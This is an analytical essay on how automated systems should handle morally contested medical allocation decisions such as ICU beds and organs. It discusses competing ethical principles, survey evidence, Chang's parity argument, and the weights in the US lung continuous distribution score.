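# How automated systems should handle morally contested allocation decisions

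## What makes an allocation decision morally contested

An allocation decision is a choice about who gets a resource when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. In medicine the resource may be a donated organ, an intensive-care bed, a ventilator or a scarce drug, and the people who go without may die. Such decisions are older than computers. In the 1940s an American committee sent the new drug penicillin to soldiers before civilians, and in the 1960s committees in Seattle chose patients for dialysis by prognosis, current health, dependants and social worth (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009, *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*).

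Formulas have since taken over part of this work. When Persad and colleagues wrote, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs organ allocation in the United States, was using points systems. These combined a patient's current condition, time on the waiting list and biological match with the donor, weighted differently for different organs. Such a formula is a scoring rule, which weights facts about each candidate and combines them into one number. Software can apply the rule to thousands of candidates and can also predict inputs such as a patient's chance of survival.

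Deciding how much weight to give each allocation criterion is a moral choice that medical need alone cannot settle. As Persad and colleagues write, "there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation". Biology determines how long a patient is likely to live after a transplant, but someone has to decide how much those years should count against another patient's long wait.

An allocation decision is morally contested when defensible moral evaluations favour different people, even if everyone agrees on the facts. A moral evaluation is a judgment of which option is better according to one moral view, such as the view that we should save the most lives. In contested cases, the decision depends on how much weight each evaluation is given. Often the weights make no difference, because one candidate comes out ahead on any reasonable view.

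### The competing principles

*Most lives*, one of two common principles that aim at the greatest total benefit, directs resources to wherever they save the most people. When two patients need a single bed, it goes to the one with the larger survival gain, which is the chance of surviving with the bed minus the chance of surviving without it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* gives a simple case of two groups of patients who will all die without a ventilator. Ventilators save 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so treating ten people saves two lives in the first group and eight in the second.

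The goal of *most life-years* is to maximize the total years that survivors go on to live, which can easily conflict with saving the most lives. Persad and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who could live 10 years each. Saving the older patients would save more lives but add only 30 years in total. They say it is unclear how to weigh the number of lives against the number of years.

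*Sickest first* gives priority to the patient with the worst prospects without treatment. Emergency rooms work like this, and so does much of the allocation of livers and hearts. Some people think the worst-off patient is the one who has lived the fewest years, which leads to *youngest first* instead.

*First come, first served* and the *lottery* both arguably treat people equally. A lottery needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt, but it gives the same chance to a patient who can gain 40 years of life and one who can gain four months. Some defend first come, first served as a natural lottery, but Persad and colleagues object that it rewards people who hear about the resource early, travel fast and can queue without worrying about a job or a child.

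*Usefulness to others* can refer to future contributions, as when vaccine workers get vaccinated first in a pandemic, or past ones, as when previous organ donors get priority for an organ.

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough and that an acceptable system has to combine several. They reject two principles entirely: first come, first served, because it allows wealth and connections to determine the outcome, and sickest first, because it depends on how ill a patient is today. A patient whose liver is failing slowly may end up worse off than the one who got the organ, with no second organ available. Yet the American points systems of the time used both principles, so even the list of defensible principles is open to argument.

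Emanuel and Persad returned to the subject with other colleagues in a 2020 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on COVID-19. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (Keßler and Krumpal, 2025) summarises the article's four values as maximising benefits, treating people equally, giving priority to the worst off, and promoting and rewarding usefulness to others. (Triage is the sorting of patients by priority when not all can have treatment.) *Lottery or Triage?* lists the article's six recommendations, which include saving the most lives, prioritising frontline health workers and avoiding first come, first served. The article recommended a lottery between patients with similar prognoses, which leaves open what to do when prognoses differ and the values conflict.

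### One bed, two patients

An invented case makes the conflict concrete. One intensive-care bed is free and two patients need it.

Patient A is 70 and arrived first. A has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and a 20% chance without it, and would live 10 more years if they survived. Patient B is 35. B has a 50% chance of surviving with the bed and a 5% chance without it, and would live 40 more years if they survived.

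| Principle | What it compares | Patient A | Patient B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | Survival gain | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | A |
| Most life-years | Survival gain × years ahead | 0.60 × 10 = 6 | 0.45 × 40 = 18 | B |
| Sickest first | Chance of surviving without the bed | 0.20 | 0.05 | B |
| First come, first served | Order of arrival | First | Second | A |
| Lottery | Nothing | Equal chance | Equal chance | Neither |

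Usefulness to others has no row because the case contains nothing about the patients' work or families.

In 100 such pairs, if the bed always goes to the A patient, 85 people survive on average, 80 A patients with the bed and 5 B patients without it. If it always goes to the B patient, 70 survive. But the 85 have about 1,000 years of life ahead of them in total, while the 70 have about 2,200. The choice is between 15 more lives and 1,200 more years. Persad and colleagues would exclude first come, first served and sickest first, but that does not settle the choice, because saving the most lives still favors the A patient and saving the most life-years still favors the B patient.

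*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* reports simulations of several ventilator protocols. On average, the protocols that saved more lives also saved more life-years, and an age-based protocol did best on both measures. For someone choosing a policy for a whole population, the trade-off between saving lives and saving life-years may therefore be small or absent. But the results varied a lot around that average, and it is little help to a doctor choosing between two patients who need the same bed.

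### Four sources of difficulty

People can be stuck over A and B for quite different reasons.

People may not trust the estimates. This factual uncertainty matters because different estimates can change which patient a principle favours. If a better model raised B's chance of survival with the bed from 0.50 to 0.70, B's survival gain would be 0.65, and the principle of saving the most lives would favour B instead of A.

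Doctors on the same unit may accept all the same numbers and still have a moral disagreement. One wants as many patients as possible to leave the unit alive. Another thinks that a 35-year-old should come before a 70-year-old because the younger patient has had far fewer years of life.

Moral uncertainty is being unsure which moral view is right. A single person can be morally uncertain, and so can a body such as a hospital board, even when its members don't disagree. For example, every member might be unsure whether 15 lives outweigh 1,200 years of life.

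Finally, the choice may be hard in itself. In a hard choice, the options can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Some philosophers describe such options as "on a par". Someone might find A and B on a par even with no doubts about the facts or their own values.

Better prediction deals only with factual uncertainty, as the case of perfect prediction shows. Suppose two patients, A and B, are candidates for one hospital bed, and a system knows for certain what would happen to each with and without it. A patient needs the bed if they would live with it and die without it. Suppose A needs it in 60 cases out of 100 and B in 45, the patients' fates are independent, and the bed never harms anyone. Then only A needs the bed in 33 cases, only B needs it in 18, and it makes no difference to either in 22. Few people would quarrel over those 73 cases.

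In the other 27, both patients live with the bed and die without it. The "most lives now" rule gives a tie, since either choice saves one life, and "sickest first" also gives a tie. "Most life-years" favours B by 40 years to 10, while "first come, first served" favours A. The dispute remains even though no fact is uncertain. Good prediction is worthwhile because it can make contested cases rarer, but it cannot resolve the rest.

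### How far people really disagree

The COVID-19 pandemic offered an unusual chance to compare allocation rules, because many countries had to write them for the same shortage within a few months. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) compared 21 intensive-care guidelines from 13 countries, as they stood in June 2020. It excluded the United States, whose guidelines other researchers had just reviewed.

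The guidelines agreed on a good deal. Thirteen expressly aimed at the greatest benefit for the greatest number, and 18 ranked patients by their short-term prognosis. They diverged on other criteria, as the counts by Aquino and colleagues show. Guidelines that did not mention a criterion are in neither column for that criterion.

| Criterion | Guidelines for using it | Guidelines against |
|---|---|---|
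| Age | 12 | 3 |
| Disability | 9 | 1 |
| Medical grounds for excluding whole categories of patient | 9 | 6 |
| Order of arrival | 3 | 5 |
| Lottery | 2 | 1 |
| Social value | 1 | 6 |

The row for age overstates the split a little. Most of the 12 used age only alongside medical criteria, and just two defended excluding patients by age outright. More importantly, the guidelines offered little or no advice on reconciling criteria that conflict. A doctor choosing between A and B could have found both short-term and long-term survival on the approved list, with no indication of which should take priority.

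Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020) were more optimistic. In *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, they compared six European guidelines and saw an emerging consensus around prognosis. But those guidelines could lead to different choices between A and B. The Swiss and Austrian guidelines referred only to short-term survival, which favours A. The German one left room for considering long-term prognosis and the Italian one for considering a shorter remaining lifespan, and either could favour B. They also found no guideline in favour of a lottery or first come, first served, whereas Aquino and colleagues quote the Belgian society's guideline, which describes these as the "most useful and fair criteria" between patients of comparable urgency. The two teams may have read different versions.

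The public was no more united than the committees that write guidelines. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys run in the United Kingdom in 2020. In the first, 525 people named features that doctors should or should not consider; 81% named age as something to consider and 19% as something to leave out. In the second, a separate group of 505 people rated 30 features on a scale from strongly against a patient to strongly in favour.

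Respondents disagreed about how to treat a low chance of survival, which 51% counted against the patient, 28% counted in the patient's favour, and 21% thought should not count. Chan and colleagues suggest that intuitions conflict here, with some people seeing a ventilator likely to be wasted and others seeing someone worse off who needs help more. Large majorities also favoured patients who would die very soon without a ventilator (86%) and patients who had waited a long time (84%), which in the invented case would favour B and A respectively. On average, respondents counted a longer life expectancy in a patient's favour and, more weakly, being older. They rated each feature separately, so the survey cannot show how they would decide when two features conflict.

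In 2023, Keßler and Krumpal had 1,998 people in Europe and North America decide which of two fictional patients should get the only ventilator, with eight attributes varied at random. Having an 80% chance of survival rather than 20% made a patient 29.9 percentage points more likely to get it, while being 75 rather than 25 made a patient 28.3 points less likely. These effects are nearly equal in size, and they conflict when the older patient is more likely to survive. When participants could leave the decision to a lottery, they did so for 20.3% of pairs, and 61.6% of them did so at least once. The participants were online volunteers with an average age of 36, so an older public might weigh youth differently.

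The same people then rated eight allocation rules for fairness from 1 to 6. Putting patients with the best prognosis first scored 5.0 and putting the sickest first scored 4.2, although the two rules will often give priority to different patients. First come, first served scored 3.3 and a pure lottery 2.4. So part of the conflict is within individuals, who can consider two incompatible rules fair.

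Surveyed bioethicists split almost evenly on about the most basic question in their field, which is what to do when there are too few lifesaving resources for everyone at risk of death. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the United States, a little under half of those they contacted. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) describes the sample as presenters at the field's main American conference in 2021 or 2022 and people affiliated with American bioethics programmes. Of the respondents, 48% chose saving the most lives and 44% chose giving everyone an equal chance.

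On age, 63% thought it equally important to prevent a death whether the person was young or old. Some may have picked that answer because they could not decide, since on a related question 71% accepted weighing both the length and the quality of a patient's life after an expensive treatment. Still, Pierson told Kusterbeck in an interview that the public tends to favour younger patients, and that such a gap raises doubts about whether patients will accept what ethicists recommend. Handing the question to experts would therefore not remove the disagreement and might add a new one between experts and the public.

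Committees, the public and specialists are all divided over whether to save the most lives or the most years of life, and whether to prioritize people with the best prognosis or those with the greatest need. Each side has reasons that the other can understand. Some of the answers people gave may still be indefensible, since some respondents will have misread a question and some views do not survive scrutiny.

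When evaluations of patients A and B conflict, a system that ranks them for a bed can show the competing evaluations to a person, who then has to choose while the bed stands empty and both patients get worse. Or it can combine the evaluations into one recommendation, which means somebody has already decided, perhaps months earlier and perhaps without noticing, how many years of life count as much as 15 lives. The question is which of these the system should do, and how it can do either in time for the bed to help A or B.

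## The case for showing the disagreement and the case for one recommendation

The best-known argument for showing the disagreement comes from Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford. In *Human in the Loop!*, a 2024 book chapter, she accepts that machines will keep making choices for people, but objects that their designers have left no room for hard choices, in which two options are on a par. She says a machine faced with a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input", a line that Wang (2026) quotes and then criticises in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. A person then decides by committing to one of the options.

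For patients A and B, the system would report that saving the most lives favours A and saving the most life-years favours B, without recommending either. It could not toss a coin instead. Chang allows arbitrary picking when the chooser is uncertain, when the options cannot be compared, or when the difficulty comes from a vague word. But she thinks two options being on a par is never enough to justify picking arbitrarily.

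### The small-improvement argument

Chang bases her case for parity on what she calls the small-improvement argument. Goodman (2021) works through it using apple pie and lemon sorbet in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, but the same steps apply to A and B.

1. A doctor compares A and B as candidates for the bed, taking everything relevant into account, and judges that neither is better.
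2. The doctor learns that A's chance of surviving with the bed is 81%, not 80%. This improved patient, A+, is a better candidate than A.
3. A+ still doesn't seem a better candidate than B, because one percentage point is too little to settle the matter.
4. If A and B had been equally good candidates, any improvement to A would have put A ahead of B. It didn't, so they were not equal.
5. A is therefore not better than B, not worse and not equal.

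Chang argues that two things can be hard to compare without being incomparable. Laitinen and Sahlgren retell her example in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*. Michelangelo is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad composer, so sculptors and composers are comparable, and the difficulty of comparing Michelangelo with Mozart must have another source. In the same way, a 70-year-old whose chance of survival would rise from 20% to 21% with the bed has a plainly weaker claim than B. Patients like A can therefore be compared with B, which leaves parity as the explanation for why choosing between A and B is hard.

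It also leaves open the possibility that one candidate really is better and the doctor can't tell which. Chang answers with the dessert example. Someone who has tasted both desserts knows exactly how much they like each, but may still find that adding whipped cream to the pie doesn't decide it, so the choice can stay hard even when there is nothing left to find out.

That answer is weaker for A and B, because nobody has authority over who ought to get a bed in the way people have authority over their own tastes. A doctor unmoved by one percentage point may not know how many years of life count as much as a life. Wang reports that only a minority of philosophers think all hard choices are hard because of ignorance, and rejects that view, but even if some choices are on a par, this one may not be. Chang's ban on arbitrary picking applies only when options are on a par, so if the doctor is morally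 uncertain instead, Chang's account permits a coin toss.

### Does parity set a limit on machines?

Goodman takes the argument further and concludes that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. Given any two numbers, the first is larger than, smaller than or equal to the second, with no fourth possibility.

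Scoring rules have the same limitation. If a rule counts one life saved as worth 80 years of life, A scores 0.60 × 80 + 6 = 54 and B scores 0.45 × 80 + 18 = 54, so they tie. If A's chance of survival with the bed rises to 81%, A scores 54.9 and gets the bed. Changing the weight doesn't help, because even a small improvement will break a tie under any weight.

Treating scores within one point of each other as level would correctly make A+ and B level, but it would also make A+ and A level, although A+ is clearly the better candidate. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that parity, unlike equality, doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. A+ can be on a par with B, and B with A, while A+ is better than A. Parity therefore has to be recorded pair by pair, which they think would make the training data for a learning system hugely complex. Parity is also awkward for a waiting list, which puts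 everyone in a single order.

Wang agrees that systems built to optimise cannot recognise hard choices, but thinks Chang and Goodman have drawn the wrong lessons. One of Wang's objections is that they are vague about which machines they mean. Goodman covers two kinds of machine learning and wrote before ChatGPT. When asked about a hard choice, an advanced language model can often describe the choice as hard and explain which option does better on which value. Wang doesn't count this as facing the choice, since the model is predicting text and has nothing at stake. But an accurate description may be enough for showing a disagreement to a doctor.

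Wang also asks why a machine should have to recognise hard choices at all. Ordinary computer programs have made decisions for people for decades without doing so, and few have complained. Wang's paper contains a partial reply: newer systems have wider uses and less direct supervision, so failing to recognise hard choices matters more. Wang also imagines experts who agree, with complete certainty, that no single set of weights is correct. A system with one fixed set would then conflict with all their views.

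Another objection is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, which machines don't respond to. This seems right, but it barely weakens her practical proposal. A hospital can program a system to stop under stated conditions without assuming that the system finds any choice hard. Choosing those conditions is the difficult part. Wang sketches one approach, checking whether several acceptable sets of weights lead to the same option.

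### Who can make the commitment?

If the system stops, a doctor has to choose. Chang argues that when the reasons for two options don't settle the choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of them. Someone torn between law and philosophy who commits to philosophy now has more reason to be a philosopher. Chang still defended this view in February 2026, in *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. She compared a machine that forces a ranking to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. The career may be a good one, but the child has given up some control over who to become.

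The comparison fits choices about one's own life but not the decision about who gets the bed, because neither A nor B is choosing anything. A doctor's commitment to putting younger patients first may give the doctor a reason, but it is hard to see why A should have to die for it. From A's position, the doctor is another parent. Laitinen and Sahlgren reach the related conclusion that robots cannot make such commitments and that no human is well placed to make them for robots.

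A whole society may be better placed to make this commitment. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies Chang's idea to public questions, including whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. If everyone who might one day need a bed shares in the commitment, A has at least had a part in making it. But because a society can't make a new commitment each time a bed comes free, it has to commit through a law or a published policy, which a machine could then apply.

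Goodman's main example supports the same conclusion. Designers of a hiring system must choose between definitions of fairness that cannot all be met at once, and Goodman thinks these are on a par. People must commit to one, and the system can then apply it. So although Goodman's argument starts from a limit on machines, it allows a system to give one recommendation per case, provided that people have chosen the values behind it.

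### From one patient's values to two patients

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that gave cancer doctors a ranked list of treatments in green, amber and red groups. It ranked them by disease-free survival, so it prioritized a longer life, whatever the patient wanted. Some people with a terminal illness want more chemotherapy and others want palliative care. McDougall therefore calls for "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by the patient's own goals.

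One objection is that Watson only advised, and the doctor and patient could still discuss values once they had the list. McDougall replies that the patient would then be reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's values. The doctor and patient might also assume that the top treatment is the right one, when it is right only for someone who wants to live as long as possible.

This argument is hard to apply to A and B. A cancer patient's values should decide the treatment because the patient has to live with it, but A's values have no such authority over B. If both want to live, their wishes don't settle who gets the one bed. The system could adapt to the doctor's values instead, but then a patient's survival would depend on which doctor was on duty, and McDougall argues against imposing other people's values on patients.

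Two parts of McDougall's argument still hold. Patients should decide, according to their own values, whether they want intensive care at all, and if patient A doesn't want it, the conflict disappears. The objection to hidden values is also at least as strong when the person who loses out never sees the ranking.

McDougall mentions a closer parallel, a simulation built for a bitterly disputed urban planning process. Its designers decided not to favour any group's values in advance and let each group judge the options by its own values. An allocation system could do the same for people who prioritise saving lives and people who prioritise saving life-years. They would understand their disagreement better, but somebody would still have to choose, and sooner than in a planning dispute, because B can't wait as long.

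### Hidden values and legitimacy

A single recommendation can hide a value choice from the people it affects. The scoring rule above puts A first at 81 years of life per life saved and B first at 79. If the system used 81, B's family would hear only that it had ranked A higher. They couldn't object to the number because they wouldn't know about it, and quite possibly nobody with authority over the hospital approved it.

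Legitimacy here means that those bound by a decision have reason to accept how it was made, even if they dislike the result. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, argue that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to see its values represented there. They add that expert committees often hold different values from the community around them. If a programmer sets the weight, the public has even less say than it does with a committee.

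A human decision would not necessarily be more open. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that when judges respond rationally to moral uncertainty about what they ought to do, their written opinions will generally not match how they reached the decision, even when their reasons are good ones. A doctor who picks A after weighing several moral views may likewise write down only "better prognosis", so showing the disagreement to the doctor would not inform B's family.

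The argument from legitimacy is an argument for publishing the weights and having someone with authority choose them. A hospital that has done both can give one recommendation without hiding anything important. If it has done neither, showing the conflict to a doctor at least keeps the doctor from mistaking the programmer's choice for a medical finding.

Cox has another argument that applies even to published weights. People who say that machines should decide whenever they decide better assume that we know what "better" means. When we don't, picking one objective and building it in is a poor response, partly because it ignores how much is at stake on each view. A board that slightly favours saving the most lives might build in that rule alone. The bed would then go to a patient whose survival gain was 1 point higher, even if another patient stood to live 40 years longer. This counts against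 building in a single view, but a system can weigh several views and still give one recommendation.

### Like cases and tired reviewers

The strongest reason for having the system resolve the conflict is that like cases should be treated alike. If two hospitals each have an A patient and a B patient, and one doctor chooses A while the other chooses B, the B patient at the first hospital can fairly ask why the B patient at the second was chosen, and the reason may be that a different doctor was on shift.

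Inconsistency can also waste years of life without saving more lives. Suppose a third patient, C, has the same chance of survival as B but would live only 20 more years. One reviewer handles 100 pairs like A and B and always gives the bed to A, to save more lives. Another handles 100 pairs like A and C and always gives the bed to C, to save more years.

| Who gets the bed | Survivors | Years of life |
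|---|---|---|
| A over B, and C over A | 85 + 70 = 155 | 1,000 + 1,200 = 2,200 |
| B over A, and A over C | 70 + 85 = 155 | 2,200 + 900 = 3,100 |

If both reviewers had chosen the other way, the same number of people would have survived and they would have had 900 more years of life in total. Each choice is defensible alone, but anyone who cares about lives and life-years should prefer the second row. A scoring rule with one fixed weight can't produce the first row, because choosing A over B means counting a life as worth at least 80 years, and choosing C over A means counting it as worth no more than 20. The reviewers could defend both choices only by citing another consideration that distinguishes B from C.

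Goodman calls inconsistency "a mark of agency", arguing that people form some preferences only in the act of choosing. That is a reasonable defence of inconsistency in choices people make for themselves, such as a career, but it does little to justify a patient losing a bed because of another doctor's preferences. Consistency is also risky, because if 81 is a bad number, a national system will make the same mistake about every pair it ranks, whereas doctors who disagree will at least make different ones.

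The conditions in which people decide also matter. A kidney surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg about a 3 a.m. call after a donor had died in a car crash. The surgeon had a few minutes to choose which patient would get the kidney, and the chance of a successful transplant was falling all the time. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to look at charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others.

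Committees do better than individuals, but perhaps not by much. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that members of hospital ethics committees rarely have time to study all the information, and that committees listen to some members more than others. Individuals also judge the same case differently on different days, or when the wording or order of the cases changes. So when a person receives competing evaluations, tiredness and favouritism may affect the decision even if the original disagreement was reasonable.

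This argument compares reviewers at their worst with a rule working as intended. A rule can also be biased, through a feature such as a postcode that stands in for race or wealth. A surgeon with ten quiet minutes might notice something about a patient that no one had thought to include in the rule.

### Passing on the blame

Showing a disagreement can also move responsibility onto the reviewer without improving the choice. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* uses an example about two farmers to illustrate Joseph Raz's view that legal authorities serve people by settling moral conflicts for them. The farmers agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what fairness requires, so they go to an arbitrator. An arbitrator who told them to divide it fairly would not help them. A system that tells a doctor that saving the most lives favours A and saving the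 most life-years favours B may be similarly unhelpful, particularly if the doctor had already worked that out.

The hospital can then say that a human decided. Danaher cites work on "moral crumple zones" in automated driving, where the people using a system take the blame for failures that its designers and owners controlled. A doctor who gets the two evaluations and no guidance could be blamed in a similar way.

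Danaher proposes giving some of these choices to machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for the outcome. In triage, whoever decides fails one of the patients and may feel guilty and be blamed, however carefully they chose, while a machine suffers none of this. Danaher's conditions are that the system must be reliable and deal with the moral trade-offs involved, and that people shouldn't delegate so much that they get out of practice at moral judgment.

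However, people who hand over a decision have still made a choice. Danaher discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources would be as responsible for the result as if they had allocated them personally. Danaher replies that someone can be right to send a dispute to an arbitrator without being responsible for the ruling. This reply is persuasive when the parties have accepted the arbitrator, but A and B never agreed to the software.

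Organisations may also use the machine as an excuse. Danaher cites Facebook, which denied responsibility after its automated recommendations helped place antisemitic advertisements. In response, Danaher proposes that people openly debate whether to delegate before they do it. That is sensible, but it means the case for sparing doctors the blame depends on somebody else having taken responsibility for the rule.

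### One recommendation with dissent attached

A system can recommend one option and also show the disagreement. For example, it could recommend A and add that the principle of saving the most life-years favours B, by 18 expected years to 6. The doctor could then act on the recommendation in an emergency, but would be warned that the choice is contested if there was time to consider it. Other doctors on the unit would start from the same recommendation if they got the same case.

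Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a variant in which the surgeon decides first. An AI trained on that surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of conflicts then predicts what the surgeon would decide without ignorance, confusion or bias. The surgeon can be more confident if the prediction matches the decision, and otherwise has a reason to stop and reflect, and perhaps to ask an ethics committee if there is time. The AI could also show how many people in the hospital or among the public would decide differently.

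An AI modeled on a surgeon's own judgments protects better against a temporary lapse in judgment than against a mistaken principle. If a surgeon always chooses to save the most life-years, the AI will recommend that too, while a colleague's AI may recommend the opposite. Showing how many others disagree helps a little, though the majority can be wrong. Any recommendation, with or without the dissent shown, may also sway the reviewer more than it should, and experiments are needed to test this.

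The other middle position is for people to settle the values in advance and let the system resolve each case. Wang describes how researchers did the groundwork for this with donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gets them to sicker patients but adds transport time and risk. Using past US records, the researchers simulated hundreds of versions of the allocation rule and compared total deaths, regional inequality, distance travelled and how ill the recipients were. They could discard any version that another matched or beat on every measure. Choosing among the rest meant accepting worse results on one measure for better results on another, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

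With this division of labour, policymakers see the disagreement when no particular patient is waiting for their decision, and a surgeon with a liver to allocate gets one ranked list. This answers most of the complaints on both sides, but it can't guarantee that the policymakers foresaw the surgeon's case.

### Which cases suit which approach

Whether a system should show the disagreement or give one recommendation depends mostly on whether a legitimate rule exists. If a body with authority over the hospital has publicly decided how to weigh saving more lives against saving more years of life, showing a doctor every conflict mainly gives the doctor a chance to overrule that decision. It is then worthwhile to show conflicts only in cases the rule didn't anticipate. Without such a rule, a system that gives one recommendation leaves the moral choice to its designers, so a person should see the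 conflict if at all possible.

Time pressure favors giving one recommendation. Flagging a disagreement is useful only if a reviewer can respond before the resource or the patient is lost. Wang says that constantly returning hard choices to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and make it dangerous, and suspects that the same is true in much of healthcare. But much of healthcare is slower than driving. Unlike a surgeon at 3 a.m., a committee deciding which patients will get a scarce drug next month has time to argue.

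The number of contested cases matters because reviewers have limited attention. A unit with two a month can discuss both properly. With 200 a day, reviewers are likely to start approving whatever comes first on the screen, so human review delays decisions while adding little judgment. Inconsistency also does more harm when there are many cases, because pairs like A and B and pairs like A and C will both keep turning up.

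There is a strong case for a second look before a kidney transplant, when there is time for one, because the transplant can't be undone. A hospital rationing a course of drugs, by contrast, can act on a recommendation today and change the order next week. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. B has a 5% chance without the bed, and after an hour of careful discussion, the bed may come too late to help.

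The conditions that favour giving one recommendation often occur alongside those that favour showing the disagreement. In the spring of 2020, intensive-care doctors had little time and many patients, which favours one recommendation. But their guidelines gave little help when criteria conflicted, so a system often had no legitimate rule to apply. By then it was too late to do either well. The weight given to years of life against lives saved should have been settled before the beds ran out.

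## Settling the value question in advance, in the allocation rule

Organ transplant systems settle most of their moral disagreements before any particular patient is involved. A committee agrees on a scoring rule, a governing board approves it, and software applies it each time a donor organ becomes available. The rule already sets how to weigh urgency against years of life, so nobody has to argue about it when an organ is offered. The American lung score shows how people develop such a rule, since its formulas, its weights and much of the debate over them are public.

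### How the lung score works

In March 2023, lungs became the first organ that the United States allocated by "continuous distribution". *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that the previous system sorted candidates into 36 classes, by features such as blood type and distance from the donor, before ranking them within each class. As a result, a much sicker candidate 251 nautical miles away could not rank above one 249 nautical miles away.

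Continuous distribution drops the classes and gives every candidate a score out of 100 for each offer of lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American allocation policy under federal oversight, changed the weights used in the score in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the old and new weights.

| Component | What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 |
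|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biological disadvantage | A blood type, antibodies or a height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
| Childhood | Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
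| Past donation | Having given an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

The table includes several of the competing principles. The first row is sickest first, the second is a limited version of most life-years, the fourth favours the young, and the fifth rewards past usefulness to others. The rule gives no credit for time on the waiting list.

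For a candidate aged 12 or over, the calculation runs as follows.

1. A statistical model predicts how many days of the next year the candidate would live without a transplant. It uses facts such as age, diagnosis, oxygen needs and how far the candidate can walk in six minutes.
2. A formula turns that number of days, *d*, into urgency points: 23.61 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24. Someone who would live the whole year gets 0 points, someone who would live half of it gets 3.9, and someone who would live three months gets 10.
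3. A second model predicts how many of the 1,826 days after a transplant the candidate would live. Here the points rise in a straight line, at 4.72 for each expected year.
4. The candidate gets points for biology, childhood and past donation. Blood type O earns 4.72, for example, and blood type AB earns none.
5. The computer adds points for distance, which depend on where the donor is, and ranks everyone by the total.

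The curve in step 2 is as much a value choice as the weights are. A straight line would give 11.8 points to someone with half a year to live, three times what they get under the actual curve, which reserves most of the points for people very close to death.

Adding everything into one total also fixes how much each factor counts relative to the others. A candidate who once donated a kidney gets 4.72 points, the same as for one more expected year of life after the transplant. Being a child is worth four such years. Committee members may never have compared donation with survival in this way, but the computer applies the same rate in every ranking.

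### Where the weights came from

The committee that designed the score first asked what weights the old system had implied, so analysts worked out the points formula that would best reproduce its classes. Miller and Alcorn report that, for adult donors, distance made up 81% of that formula and medical priority only 10%. The 250-mile boundary, seemingly an administrative detail, had more influence over who got lungs than how ill the patients were. No one had examined the policy this way before, and probably no one would have proposed 81% openly.

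OPTN then asked people what they wanted, using a method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Participants compare two considerations at a time and say which matters more. For instance, OPTN (2020) asked them to compare medical urgency with survival after transplant, and with the biological factors that make a patient hard to match. A calculation converts the answers into weights. Someone who thinks urgency matters twice as much as biology, and that biology and distance matter equally, ends up with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%.

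Only 196 people took part, and most of the invitations went to transplant professionals, patients and their organisations. Overall, participants favoured children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are hard to match. Efficiency ranked low except among people from the organisations that recover organs from donors and handle the logistics. The exercise therefore gathered the values of people who knew the field and cannot replace a survey of the public.

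It didn't fix the weights directly either. The final weight for biological disadvantage was 15%. Miller and Alcorn write that respondents gave it about 40%, but they also describe two versions with a 17% weight as the closest to what respondents preferred. These two claims seem inconsistent.

The committee then had ten sets of weights tested on a computer model of lung allocation, four in a first round and six in a second. In the second round, every set reduced deaths on the waiting list and increased the typical distance that lungs travelled. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also calculated how much raising each goal's weight advanced that goal. They found that raising the weight given to children above 30% brought them no further benefit.

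The most important moral decision was how to balance urgency against outcomes. The previous score had given urgency twice the weight of outcomes. Respondents preferred equal weights, and the committee proposed 25% for each. It also extended the prediction of post-transplant survival from one year to five, partly because commenters had said one year was too short to capture long-term benefit. The OPTN board approved the proposal in December 2021, after two months of public comment that year.

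*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the first studies, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. But at a committee meeting in November 2025, a representative of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, argued that the improvements couldn't be credited to the score alone (summarised in OPTN, 2025).

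### An emergency change to the weights

HRSA also objected, having found that more organs were going to patients out of turn since the score was introduced, a problem linked to the pressure to place organs quickly. OPTN's board asked the lung committee for changes that would shorten organs' journeys and reduce the number of hospitals near the top of each list.

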